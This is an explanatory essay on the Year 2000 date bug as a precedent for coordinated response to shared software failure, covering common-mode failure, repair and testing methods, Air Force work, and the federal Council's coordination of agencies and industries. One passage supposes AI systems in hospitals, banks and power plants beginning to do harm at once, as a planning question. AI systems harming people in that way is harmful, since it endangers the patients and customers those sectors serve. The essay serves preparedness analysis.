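# The Year 2000 computer problem as a precedent for coordinating against a shared software failure

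## The date fault and why it threatened many sectors at once

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way computer programs stored dates. To save space, programmers recorded only the last two digits of a year, so that 68 stood for 1968, and the program supplied the 19. In 2000, such a program could read the year as 1900 or reject it. The fault was present in payrolls, bank ledgers, power stations, hospital equipment and air traffic systems around the world, and governments and companies spent very large sums finding and repairing it between 1996 and 2000. Thomas, who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte during the 1990s, puts the cost at $300 billion to $500 billion in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), but warns that the evidence for the figure is poor.

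Programmers first stored years as two digits to save space. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the price of memory in an IBM computer of the early 1960s as about $1 a byte. Punched cards of the time held 80 characters each. Hardly anyone expected the programs to last. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the Y2K effort, had written some of them in the 1960s and 1970s, and reportedly told Congress that he had been proud of the space he saved. Memory later became cheap, but new software still had to exchange data with old software, and keeping two digits was easier than translating between formats. Some manufacturers were still building the fault into new products in 1999.

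### The arithmetic

A program that needs a person's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, a program that stored years as two digits computed 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, which was correct. In 2000 the same program computed 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35.

The effect depended on the rest of the program. If it could not store a minus sign, it recorded 65 instead of -65 and treated a 35-year-old as someone of retirement age. A similar error occurred at the German Opera in Berlin, where the payroll software took the year to be 1900. Thomas reports that it calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95, and the parents lost a state subsidy for families with children.

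Programs also compare and sort dates. A credit card that expired in 00 looked as if it had expired almost a century earlier. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve as the latest bulletin because its system treated 99 as later than 00. Leap years were a separate problem. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 had a 29 February. Programmers who knew about the exception for years divisible by 100 but not the one for years divisible by 400 got 2000 wrong, although the simpler rule of a leap year every four years gave the right result.

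The fault took effect when a program first handled a date beyond 1999, which could be well before midnight on 31 December, although the danger was greatest at the date change itself. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls a bank that chose a new accounts package in 1986. His manager worked out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the end of 1999, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. A survey cited by the Senate Special Committee found that 37% of 128 large US companies had had a Y2K failure by March 1998, up from 7% three months earlier.

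### A stop, a visible error or a wrong figure

The committee distinguished three ways a program could fail when it misread a date. It could stop, produce obviously wrong output, or produce wrong data that nobody noticed until much later.

The most dramatic failures were those in which a system stopped working. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks of a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, and the computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. During the date change itself, a system that warns US airports of dangerous low-level winds displayed an error at eight sites and stopped working. Technicians restored it in about two hours. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, says the outage could have affected flights in severe weather.

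Visible errors did less harm because people could correct them. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, for supposedly keeping a film for 100 years. The French weather service briefly dated its maps 01/01/19100 because its software printed 19 followed by 99 + 1, or 100.

A wrong figure that looks right is much harder to deal with, because people and other machines act on it. Ten minutes after midnight Greenwich time, a weather display system for US pilots began to send out data with the year 2010. It then rejected the National Weather Service's data, and 13 flight service stations stopped getting proper updates. The most serious case in Thomas's account took far longer to discover. From January 2000 onward, PathLAN, a laboratory system used by nine British hospitals, miscalculated women's dates of birth. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results,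 and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told that they needed no further tests. No computer showed an error, and the fault came to light after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

The consequences varied with the kind of machine. In business systems, mostly mainframes, the fault threatened payments, stock records and benefits. It was also present in embedded chips, the processors built into equipment such as pumps, medical devices and plant controllers, where a failure could injure someone.

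### Common-mode failure

Organisations usually guard against breakdowns by keeping a backup. Suppose a system and its backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that day is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But if each fails only because of a fault they share, and the same event triggers it in both, they always fail together. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 100, and the backup gives no protection. When one shared cause makes many systems fail at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

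Most real cases lie between those extremes. A simple model describes them with a factor β (beta), which is the probability of the shared cause as a fraction of q, the probability that one component fails by itself. The chance that all of N components fail together is then roughly

βq + q^N

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that two components both fail is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, eleven times the figure if they were independent. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of engineering lecture notes, works through an example of ten components with the same q. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but about 10⁻⁴ with a β of only 0.01. Three components would do almost as well as ten, so beyond a certain point money spent on more backups of the same kind is wasted.

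Software is more prone than machinery to simultaneous failure from a shared cause. Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* notes that in nuclear reactor safety systems, hardware failures with a shared cause are often spread out over time, which has helped operators cope with them, but identical software in identical backup systems can fail at the same moment. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) uses past accidents to show that the risk is real.

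Y2K was unusual because the systems that shared the fault often had no code in common. Different firms had written them in different languages, but all had followed the same convention about years. The systems then all received the same bad input within a day, as the date changed. Buying the backup from another manufacturer, a normal defence against common-mode failure, therefore gave less protection than usual. Thomas thinks the main reason to take Y2K seriously is that it could make many unrelated systems fail simultaneously.

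Many devices never used a date, or used one only to print it, so the fault would not have made everything fail. The food company Kraft tested 832 of its factory controllers and found that 10% had a function involving dates, and that 4% of those had a problem with 2000. The 1 in 100 in the example above is an upper limit, and the true β for any pair of systems was usually unknown. This uncertainty was much of the difficulty in 1998, because owners could not tell a sound controller from a faulty one without checking it.

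### Failures that spread through dependence

A company could also repair every system it owned and still have to close because something it relied on had stopped working. This danger was different from the shared fault, although people at the time often confused the two.

The Senate Special Committee made electricity its top priority because little else works without it. Each of the three North American grids runs in effect as a single machine, and its operators must constantly match the power generated to the power used because nobody can store electricity in bulk. An outage in one part can therefore spread, and the committee gave the example of a plant failure in Maine that affects Florida. Telephones and payments were nearly as important. In the last days of December 1999, card machines that the bank HSBC supplied to British shops began to refuse valid cards because they looked four working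 days ahead and reached dates in 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales, even though their own systems may have been working correctly.

Some operations depended on so many suppliers that nobody could check them all. Anderson wrote that European air traffic depended on air traffic control and more than two hundred other systems, including fuel pipelines, ticketing, baggage handling and customs clearance. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed.

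The problem could also spread through exchanged data. In *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for Congress, Nunno (1999) warned that a database with correct software could still fill up with false dates from a partner, possibly in another country, that had made no repairs.

The two dangers need different remedies. An owner has to repair or replace each system that has the shared fault. The owner can prepare for dependence by holding stocks, lining up a second supplier or planning to work by hand. But the shared fault weakens those measures too, because the second supplier may have it and fail on the same day. In July 1998 Anderson estimated a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain and a 60% chance of disruption reaching Britain indirectly, through business failures overseas. He offered these figures as orders of magnitude.

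### The main actors and the order of events

A House subcommittee on government management, led by Stephen Horn, held the first hearing on Y2K and graded federal agencies on report cards. The Senate's Special Committee, led by Robert Bennett and Christopher Dodd, examined the economy sector by sector. GAO wrote guides for agencies and audited their progress, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collected their regular reports. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion ("the Council"), under John Koskinen, coordinated the national effort, and its Information Coordination Center (ICC) gathered status reports during the date change. In Britain, a public-private body called Taskforce 2000 warned industry about the problem, and the government later set up the better-funded Action 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC), under United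 Nations auspices and with World Bank money, linked the national coordinators.

Most of the dates below come from GAO, and several come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The last is the publication date of the committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), which reported hundreds of computer problems since 1 January but no serious disruption.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1996 | Horn's subcommittee holds the first congressional hearing on Y2K |
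| July 1996 | Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposes a Y2K commission to President Clinton, who does not create one |
| February 1997 | GAO lists Y2K as a high-risk area for the federal government |
| May 1997 | OMB reports that 21% of mission-critical federal systems, those that essential work depends on, are ready |
| November 1997 | Senator Bennett urges Clinton to appoint a Y2K "czar" |
| February 1998 | Clinton creates the Council |
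| April 1998 | The Senate creates its Special Committee |
| October 1998 | A new US law encourages companies to share Y2K information |
| February 1999 | The IY2KCC begins work |
| June 1999 | Clinton creates the ICC |
| December 1999 | OMB reports 99.9% of mission-critical federal systems ready; on the 30th the ICC starts round-the-clock monitoring |
| 1 January 2000 | The date change |
| 29 February 2000 | Leap day: Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility rejects the date and is out of service for about ten hours |

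The Council was created twenty-two months after the first hearing, about halfway between that hearing and the date change.

### Why nobody could order the repair

Clinton instructed federal agencies to put Y2K first, but he had far less authority over the systems that most people relied on, because private firms, local bodies and foreign organisations owned them. The United States had 6,000 hospitals, 800,000 doctors and about 3,200 electric utilities, of which some 250 investor-owned companies generated nearly 80% of the power. Regulators could press banks and stockbrokers hard, but no regulator had power over all sectors. The President charged Koskinen with overseeing the agencies, but his task with private industry was only to promote "appropriate federal roles". The Senate's Special Committee could not draft laws of its own.

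An order to fix the fault would not always have reached someone able to carry it out. Hospitals did not make the chips inside their monitors, and Nunno notes that hundreds of companies made such chips, some of them overseas. There was also no single repair to order. The Senate committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs, written in more than 500 programming languages.

All these owners did have the same deadline. In comments to GAO after the event, OMB said Y2K was much simpler than computer security because it was a finite problem with a fixed date, while security threats keep changing. Suppose AI systems in hospitals, banks and power companies began to do harm at about the same time, on a date nobody knew beforehand. Which parts of the Y2K work, from finding the fault to watching for failures, would still be possible, and which depended on knowing the date?

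## Finding, repairing and testing systems before a fixed date

Repairing a single date was usually easy, but an organisation might have thousands of programs, many poorly documented, and had to find the dates in all of them, change them consistently and test the result before 1 January 2000. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) gave US federal agencies a method in five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. According to *Background*, the opening chapter of the US National Research Council's study of the Air Force's Y2K work, planners from the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE had helped to draw up the method in 1996.

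### Five phases, counted back from the deadline

In the awareness phase, an agency's chief information officer had to explain the problem to its executives and win their formal support. GAO feared that technical staff would otherwise get neither enough money nor the cooperation of other departments. By the end of the phase, the agency needed a written strategy, a programme office led by a manager, and a contact in each main area of its work.

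During assessment, staff made an inventory of systems, recording each one's owner, the work it supported, its programming language, the other systems it exchanged data with and whether its source code still existed. Source code is the text programmers write, and without it they could not repair a program in the normal way. Most organisations had never made a complete inventory before, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). The agency then ranked its systems, planned its tests and began preparing contingency plans.

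During renovation, programmers converted, replaced or retired systems. They had to record each change and tell everyone who exchanged data with the changed system, because a correct repair in one place could cause a failure elsewhere. Validation meant testing the repaired systems, and implementation meant putting them back into service. Agencies could not switch everything over at once, so GAO expected some to run old and new versions side by side for a time.

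GAO set the timetable by counting back from the date change. It estimated that formal testing finds 80% to 90% of software errors and that the rest appear only in use, so it wanted the last tests finished by autumn 1999 to leave time for corrections. It also expected validation to take more than a year and over half of the budget, so renovation had to end by mid-1998. Many agencies were already behind when GAO published the guide in September 1997. Only 12 of the 24 largest had finished their assessments, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

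The government's later targets were September 1998 for renovation, January 1999 for validation and March 1999 for implementation. An agency that met all three would have finished nine months before the year 2000.

### Which systems came first

GAO assumed that some agencies would not have enough time, money or skilled staff to repair everything. It told agencies to sort their systems into three groups: those they must repair or replace because essential work depended on them, those they should repair because they supported important functions, and those they could leave until later. Within each group, agencies were to rank systems by how much harm a failure would do and when they expected it. A system that projected payments a year ahead could need attention before a more important one that handled only the current date.

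Some old software needed no repair, and an organisation could leave it alone or let it die. Brown (1999), in *Short-Term Fixes Shade Future*, cites two software specialists, McQuaid and Fischman, who warned that it was a big mistake to assume that all old software needed repair.

Connections between systems made it harder to rank them for repair. A minor program might supply data to a critical one, so an agency that postponed the minor repair could lose both. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the process "deceptively complicated" for this reason. In February 2000 the committee was still telling organisations to repair the less important systems they had postponed.

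### Four ways to repair a date

The most thorough repair was to expand the year to four digits. A program that stores 1965 and 2000 in full doesn't have to guess the century, and it will work until the year 10000. But this repair required converting all the old records and changing every program that read, processed or passed on the dates. An agency whose partner still sent two digits also needed a bridge, a small program that converted the dates as they arrived. Since 1988, a federal standard had recommended four-digit years for data exchanged between agencies. The National Research Council notes that, for most organisations, the cost of converting their data had seemed far greater than the danger.

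Windowing was less work because it left the two digits in place and added a rule for choosing the century. The programmer picked a pivot year, for example 30. The program then read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. For someone born in 1965, it computed the age in 2000 as

2000 − 1965 = 35

which is correct. Such a program can still represent only 100 years, however. It reads the birth year of someone born in 1925 as 2025 and computes an age of −25. On 1 January 2030 the original fault returns. The program reads 30 as 1930, and the person born in 1965 has an age of

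1930 − 1965 = −35

instead of 65.

A later pivot postpones the failure but causes more past years to be misread. Thomas describes start-up software in some personal computers that read 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079. This was sensible for a clock, since no such machine needed to show a date before 1980, but a payroll program with the same rule would have put the 1965 birth in 2065. Two systems with different pivots can also read the same year differently. If one has a pivot of 30 and the other 40, 35 means 1935 in the first and 2035 in the second. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned about both dangers in its final report.

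Some equipment had to be replaced because nobody could edit a date built into a chip. One version of PC start-up software accepted only dates from 1994 to 1999 and otherwise reset the clock to 1994, so owners had to replace the software or the computer. Many organisations also chose to modernise their systems at the same time, which gave them a second large project with the same deadline. GAO warned that some replacement systems might not be ready for testing until late 1999. Arthur Gross, then chief information officer of the US tax service, compared doing both to the scene in *Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid* where Sundance refuses to jump off a cliff into a river because he cannot swim, and Butch tells him that the fall will kill him. *Managing ICT Complexity* (2007), another chapter of the National Research Council's study, repeats the comparison to make the point that Y2K repair was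 meant to preserve existing functions, while modernisation changed them.

The quickest repair was to set the computer's clock back 28 years. The calendar repeats every 28 years, so a machine that treated 2000 as 1972 would still have the right weekdays and leap days. Its clock would reach 00 in 2028, and until then someone would have to correct every date it printed or sent. The Senate committee said that most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock changes, and objected that these changes let owners claim compliance without removing the fault.

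Brown thought that such shortcuts repeated the original mistake of saving effort now at the expense of later needs. That is too harsh on windowing, which could keep a program working for thirty years or more and was often the only repair an organisation could finish in time. But windowing was safe only if somebody recorded the pivot year and retired the program before the window ran out. Programmers in the 1960s had wrongly expected their programs to be gone by 2000.

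### Testing from one routine to a whole chain

Before anyone could test a system, they had to decide what a correct one would do. The most common American definition of compliance came from federal purchasing rules, which required a product to process dates "accurately" in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Testers found this definition of little use because it left "accurately" undefined and, taken literally, covered every year from 1901 to 2100. Windows could not handle dates before 1980, and Unix, another widely used operating system, could not handle dates after 19 January 2038.

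GAO published a separate testing guide in November 1998. *Aligning Organizational and ICT Strategies*, also part of the National Research Council's study, describes the guide's four levels of testing. A pension payment can illustrate them. A unit test checks the smallest piece of software, such as the routine that computes a person's age. An integration test checks that this routine works with the one that determines eligibility. In a system acceptance test, the whole application runs on its real equipment and has to satisfy its users. An end-to-end test follows the payment through all the systems involved, from the claims office to the bank.

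Setting a working system's clock forward could corrupt its records, so GAO advised agencies to build an isolated test facility with copies of their data. The car maker Chrysler instead closed its Sterling Heights assembly plant in mid-1997 and set the plant's actual clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. Testing only the individual production machines would have missed both problems.

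End-to-end tests were the hardest to arrange because they needed the agreement of several owners. The participants had to decide where the test began and ended, prepare data that suited every system and settle what would count as a pass. Air Force planners sometimes discovered just before a test that a system did not work as their experts had thought, and had to redesign the test. It was often unclear who was responsible for the connections between federal, state and local governments. The Senate committee was especially worried about the agency that ran Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, because errors in those connections could delay payments or send them to the wrong people, and there were too many transactions to process by hand.

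### Why the estimates fell

In 1996, people expected repairs to business software on mainframes to cost $1 to $2 a line, and they expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few cents a line because automated tools had become fast and accurate at finding and correcting dates. Repairing an accounting program of 500,000 lines would cost $500,000 to $1 million at the price expected in 1996, but $15,000 at three cents a line.

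The two prices may not cover the same work. The Senate committee describes $1 a line as a common estimate for assessing, repairing and testing the code, and a few pennies could hardly have paid for tests between organisations. The tools also left a lot of manual work. When the Air Force scanned its programs, the software could flag thousands of dates, which staff had to check by eye. It also flagged dates that programmers had already repaired by windowing, because these still had only two digits.

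The estimates for embedded chips fell much further. A British government report cited by Thomas put the number of embedded systems worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. Research from 1997 found that around 5% of such systems failed compliance tests, rising to 50% to 80% for the more sophisticated ones. The predicted failure rate for chips was 2–3% in late 1998 and early 1999, but test results had lowered it to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999. For 7 billion devices, that reduces the number of predicted failures from 140–210 million to 70,000.

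These figures do not all measure the same thing, because a system may contain many chips and a single bad one can make it fail a test. When the work began, nobody knew which controllers in power stations, telephone exchanges or lifts used the date in a way that mattered, but testing nevertheless showed clearly that few did. Kraft's factory tests had also found a date fault in only about 0.4% of all its controllers. When a device did fail, it often kept working and only reported wrong information to managers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that too few people had asked what a predicted failure would do.

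Both changes helped those who started late. They could buy better tools and look up which equipment others had already tested instead of checking all of it again. A failure in 1996 had shown how useful a warning could be. On 31 December, the 366th day of that leap year, the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted the number of the day from 366 and got 0 where it needed a positive number. The plant shut down and some of its equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

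The savings depended on other organisations having started earlier. The early starters were mostly those that relied most on computers, and they could not risk waiting to find out whether the danger was smaller than it looked.

### The US Air Force

The Air Force had 108 bases and worked on Y2K for more than five years. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) draws on interviews at two bases, one in the United States and one overseas, interviews with headquarters units, and a workshop in April 2000. So it is better evidence of how staff experienced the work than of how much each measure achieved.

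Technical staff recognised the fault well before their commanders did. Specialists at Cheyenne Mountain, the air defence centre in Colorado, raised it in 1993, and others found it in a radar aircraft programme in 1995. Three people were then working on the problem for the whole Air Force, and one of the staff compared trying to interest its leaders to selling vacuum cleaners. The trade paper GCN (1996) reported that in March 1996 computer operators ran into the date problem during an exercise in Florida, while hurrying to finish the plan for an imaginary air campaign.

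Central policy on Y2K began only in November 1997, and it kept changing. One office in the command that moves troops and cargo said that after it found and solved a problem, the Air Force would issue a different policy three months later, and the Defense Department would issue another three months after that. Each time, staff had to repeat checks in a new format. A medical division received instructions from five units and estimated that it spent half its effort dealing with them.

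Ownership caused just as much trouble. One unit might pay for a system, another use it and a third maintain it, and two units argued for months over who owned a piece of software. Some bases preferred not to own systems because it meant less work for them. Communications staff at Yokota in Japan considered 70% of their systems to be outside local control, so they counted 70% of the assessment as already done. But shared programs also had to be checked on each base's own equipment. Central managers believed every base had new equipment, while Yokota was still using old wiring and slow modems.

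The Air Force's triage had much less effect than its planners intended. Units had to grade their systems from C1, the most critical, to C4. At first, they labeled every system mission-critical. Many units removed that label when the Defense Department set strict deadlines for mission-critical systems, then restored it when Congress offered money for such systems. Below the very top level, the grades made little difference to the work. Staff put a training CD about cargo handling through the same process as the most important command system, because senior officers would not accept any risk and the legal advice was to do everything possible.

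Solving these problems required local staff and central managers to share power. Local staff noticed faults sooner and knew their own equipment, but they could not see how a change would affect other bases. The Air Force created a temporary Y2K office, led by a general who was a pilot, because no existing office had the authority to coordinate the whole effort. Central managers could also stop people from undoing finished repairs. In late 1999 they put restrictions on changing systems that had passed their tests, and one office went from more than one software release a week to less than one change every three or four months. Staff feared that many postponed releases would arrive at once when the restrictions ended in March 2000, but this did not happen.

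Such control made even small changes laborious. Developers who wanted to add a single line break to a program of about 500,000 lines had to repeat the Y2K tests, have them independently verified and get a lieutenant general's approval.

### What the fixed date did

The deadline gave units with different commanders and budgets a reason to work together. A MITRE employee attributed the amount of sharing to "a common enemy and a common deadline". The deadline also forced the Air Force to set priorities, even though its grading scheme had failed. As testing time ran short, its leaders realized they could not check every system for every possible error. By early 1999 they were instead asking which missions the Air Force had to be able to carry out, and they concentrated on the chains of systems those missions depended on.

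A fixed date also made delays visible while there was still time to act. In September 1998, 10% of the federal government's mission-critical systems missed the target for renovation. Fifteen months remained until the date change, and GAO had said testing alone could take more than a year.

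## Coordinating sectors without the power to command them

Federal technology managers had a Y2K committee well before the President became involved. Officials from several agencies began meeting in late 1995, led by staff from the Social Security Administration, which had found the fault in its own long-range calculations in 1989. The group later joined the Chief Information Officers Council and met monthly to settle questions such as how agencies should exchange dates. But technical staff could do little without their superiors. According to the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998), the highway agency in the Department of Transportation learned of the fault in the late 1980s, but the department's acting chief information officer first heard of it in August 1996.

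Outside the government, nobody was in charge. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recalls a witness at an early hearing who feared a tragedy of the commons, in which few people would take responsibility for Y2K because it was everyone's problem.

### How the Council came about

The White House at first opposed appointing a coordinator. At a hearing on 10 July 1997, Horn asked Sally Katzen, who ran OMB's office for information policy, whether she or OMB's director had advised Clinton to speak to the public about Y2K. They had not. Katzen also argued against a "Y2K czar", saying that no central remedy would solve the problem. Six days later Horn and three other House members, from both parties, wrote to Clinton asking him to explain Y2K to the public and to appoint a senior official to coordinate the national effort. In November Senator Bennett wrote asking for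 an official who would also start a joint effort with private industry.

Clinton signed Executive Order 13073 on 4 February 1998. Koskinen, who had been OMB's deputy director for management until July 1997, started work on 9 March, with Katzen as his vice chair. Industry officials approved of Koskinen's appointment but complained that White House "foot-dragging" had left him little room for error, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998). *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998), written by the chief economist of an investment bank, was more critical, with a heading that March that read "Clinton's New Council Too Weak".

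### What the chair could order

The order, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), made the chair responsible for overseeing the agencies' repairs, speaking for the government on Y2K at home and abroad, coordinating policy with state, local and tribal governments, and promoting suitable federal roles in the private sector's work. Its wording shows the limits of his authority, since it required agencies to "assure" that no critical federal programme suffered disruption but only to "cooperate" with the private operators of banks, telephones, hospitals, transport and power.

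The Council was small, with one representative from each executive department and from any other agency Koskinen chose. The order gave it no budget. Instead, agency heads had to provide information, support and staff when he asked for them, and to send a representative senior enough to commit their agency's resources. Koskinen and the director of OMB reported to the President on the agencies' progress at least once a quarter.

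In *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, which he wrote for Government Executive during the COVID-19 pandemic, Koskinen recalls extending this reach by inviting the independent regulators to join, although they usually resist direction from the White House. The Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission were among those that agreed. They had powers over private firms that the Council lacked.

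By July 1998 John Koskinen had met the heads of 43 agencies. He was also attending the monthly management meetings of the six that OMB considered furthest behind, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Transportation. He explained in the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998) that these agencies most needed to put Y2K ahead of their other computer work, which meant postponing some of that work. The Internal Revenue Service persuaded Congress to delay parts of a new tax law that required a lot of programming, the agency that ran Medicare put off changes required by a budget law, and the Federal Aviation Administration postponed upgrades. A technical manager could not have made those decisions alone, and some needed the agreement of Congress.

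Koskinen was less willing to choose between agencies. GAO noted in March 1998 that agencies still had more than 3,500 mission-critical systems to repair and over 1,100 to replace, and thought they were unlikely to finish. It wanted him to rank systems across the government by how much their failure would harm health, safety, defence and the economy. He refused, saying that agencies had already set their priorities.

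In March 1999 OMB named 42 "high-impact" programmes, later 43, including food stamps, Medicare and federal electricity generation, and gave each a lead agency. GAO had recommended this in April 1998 so that somebody would be responsible for tests that crossed organisational boundaries. The lead agencies had to submit test schedules by 15 April and monthly reports from 15 May, but OMB's director told them to expect no extra money, according to Route Fifty's *OMB orders Y2K tests of critical services systems* (1999). States ran ten of the programmes, so federal agencies also had to help with systems they did not own. The Department of Agriculture, for example, hired a contractor to visit states and advise them on testing and contingency plans.

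### Grades, money and staff

From May 1997, OMB collected quarterly progress reports from the 24 largest departments and agencies. That August it began sorting the agencies into three tiers. Four showed too little evidence of progress, twelve showed progress but still worried OMB, and eight seemed to be on course. From June 1998, agencies in the first two tiers had to report every month.

Horn's subcommittee used the same reports, along with further checks by its staff and GAO, to assign letter grades. The government as a whole received an F in June 1998 and a D in September, and had reached a B+ by November 1999. The Department of Energy, which got two Fs in a row in 1998, later told GAO that the report cards had caught its senior managers' attention and motivated them.

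The grades were also political. Democratic staff took no part in preparing them, and Democrats on the committee complained that House Republicans had delayed the money that agencies needed. An early version of the 1999 budget included $2.25 billion in emergency funds for civilian agencies, but the House removed it because of a dispute over how to pay for it. Koskinen warned in July 1998 that some agencies might miss their deadlines if they did not have the money by 1 October. Congress approved the $2.25 billion later in October, along with $1.1 billion for the Department of Defense.

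Agencies were also short of staff. The government's personnel office let them rehire retired employees without the usual cut in pay or pension. It also let them offer staff who might leave an extra 10% of their salary, or up to 25% with special approval. The Treasury said such incentives largely solved the tax service's staffing problem.

### From 21% to 99.9%

OMB's reports gave the following shares of mission-critical systems that were compliant in the 24 agencies.

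| Date | Compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1998 | about 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

In August 1998, 3,692 of 7,343 systems were compliant. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight calculated that at the current pace the share would reach only 66% by the March 1999 deadline, and concluded that many systems would not be ready for 2000. The forecast was too pessimistic, probably in part because a system counted as compliant only once its repair was complete, so months of work on thousands of systems did not raise the percentage until near the end. Even so, only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March deadline. In November 1999, Koskinen said that fewer than ten systems still needed repair, most of them in the Department of Defense, according to Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999).

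The agencies reported all these figures themselves, and GAO warned in March 1998 that nobody was checking them consistently. OMB had not defined what an agency had to do before it could call a phase of the work complete, and an agency that was replacing a system had to report on it only if the project was at least two months late. In September 1998 OMB put the total federal cost at $5.4 billion, but GAO added up the same agencies' estimates and got $6.3 billion.

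Agencies also decided which systems were mission-critical. Removing that label, as some Air Force units did, could raise the percentage without any repairs. The figures also didn't cover the agencies' partners. By mid-February 2000, Medicare had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 health care providers and other senders, mostly because providers had not upgraded their own systems.

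Koskinen (1999), in *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, defended self-reporting before Congress. He said that most organisations had independent reviewers for their test results, and that if they had been grading their own papers, they would all have reported full compliance long before and avoided months of bad publicity. This is a good argument against widespread lying, but organisations could still have been honestly too optimistic. Stronger evidence that the reports were accurate came later, when most of the date errors in federal systems turned out to be minor. The 99.9% figure was probably close to the truth for the systems on the list.

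### Working through trade bodies

Outside the government, Koskinen had no deadlines to enforce. At an early meeting, Council members spent an afternoon listing the parts of the economy whose computer failures would seriously harm the country. They started with electricity, telephones, finance and transport, and ended with 25 areas that included water treatment, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The most relevant agency led a working group for each area. The Federal Reserve led the one for finance, and the Department of Energy worked with utilities and with the oil and gas industry. GAO later counted more than 25 groups, with links to over 250 organisations.

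The Council asked national trade bodies, most of them based in Washington, to organise the work in their industries. Many replied that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but had never run an operation. Koskinen also had to convince them that the government would help them without telling them what to do. The trade bodies that agreed surveyed their members, and the Council published summaries of the results. In early 1999 Koskinen began regular meetings with more than twenty heads of large companies and national public bodies.

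The surveys started late. Koskinen told the working groups to begin assessing their sectors in October 1998, the same month the House committee complained that the Council had released very little about the groups' work. The first quarterly assessment appeared on 7 January 1999, with less than a year left. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, it dealt almost entirely with how the sectors were coordinating and gave few figures on their readiness.

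Some industries did not want to publish any figures. Oil and gas companies feared that the public would panic if they admitted to being only 40% finished. Koskinen argued that people would believe a report of 40%, since anyone who wanted to lie would claim to be done. He added that they would then also believe the industry when it reported that it had finished.

### The electric power industry

In mid-1998 nobody knew how well prepared the power industry was. One witness told Horn's subcommittee that there were 6,000 power plants to repair and that brownouts were very likely. An association of large industrial customers complained that utilities were behind other industries. The companies that testified were at different stages. FirstEnergy in Ohio was still finishing its inventory. Texas Utilities, which had about 11,000 embedded systems, had completed a quarter of its testing, and Consolidated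 Edison in New York did not expect to finish its critical systems until the last quarter of 1999.

The Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's own body for keeping the grids stable, to assess the utilities' progress. The department later reported that this arrangement let it follow the work and see where the industry needed federal help, and that it also helped address the companies' concerns about privacy and competition. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion opened a national Y2K campaign on 28 July 1998 by focusing on electric power, according to a list of its press releases. NERC reported every quarter and published its second report on 11 January 1999.

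NERC's surveys could show which problems were common, but smaller utilities still needed help solving them. After Congress passed a law that October to protect companies that shared Y2K information, the industry's leaders began holding regional conferences for local distribution companies. The conferences covered the problems others had found, particularly in embedded chips, and how to test for them and plan for failures.

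Government agencies audited some of the utilities' reports and found no major discrepancies. In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that 99% of the nation's electricity supply was ready. Large companies generated most of that supply, so quite a few small ones could have been unprepared without changing the figure much. For the date change, the industry set up an information centre that reported to the Department of Energy, which passed the reports on to the ICC. No serious disruption followed.

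NERC already existed, and its members had good reason to care about one another's repairs because they shared the same grids. Other sectors, including water, lacked this advantage. In September 1998 David Hall, an embedded systems engineer, told Horn's subcommittee that every town he had worked with considered wastewater its most critical service, ahead of electricity. Yet he had not seen anyone at national or state level trying to bring the operators together.

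### States, towns and small firms

The Council and the National Governors' Association held summits for the states' Y2K coordinators in July 1998, March 1999 and October 1999. The invitations were partly a tactic, because Koskinen expected them to make governors learn their coordinator's name or, if they had no coordinator, quickly appoint one to avoid embarrassment.

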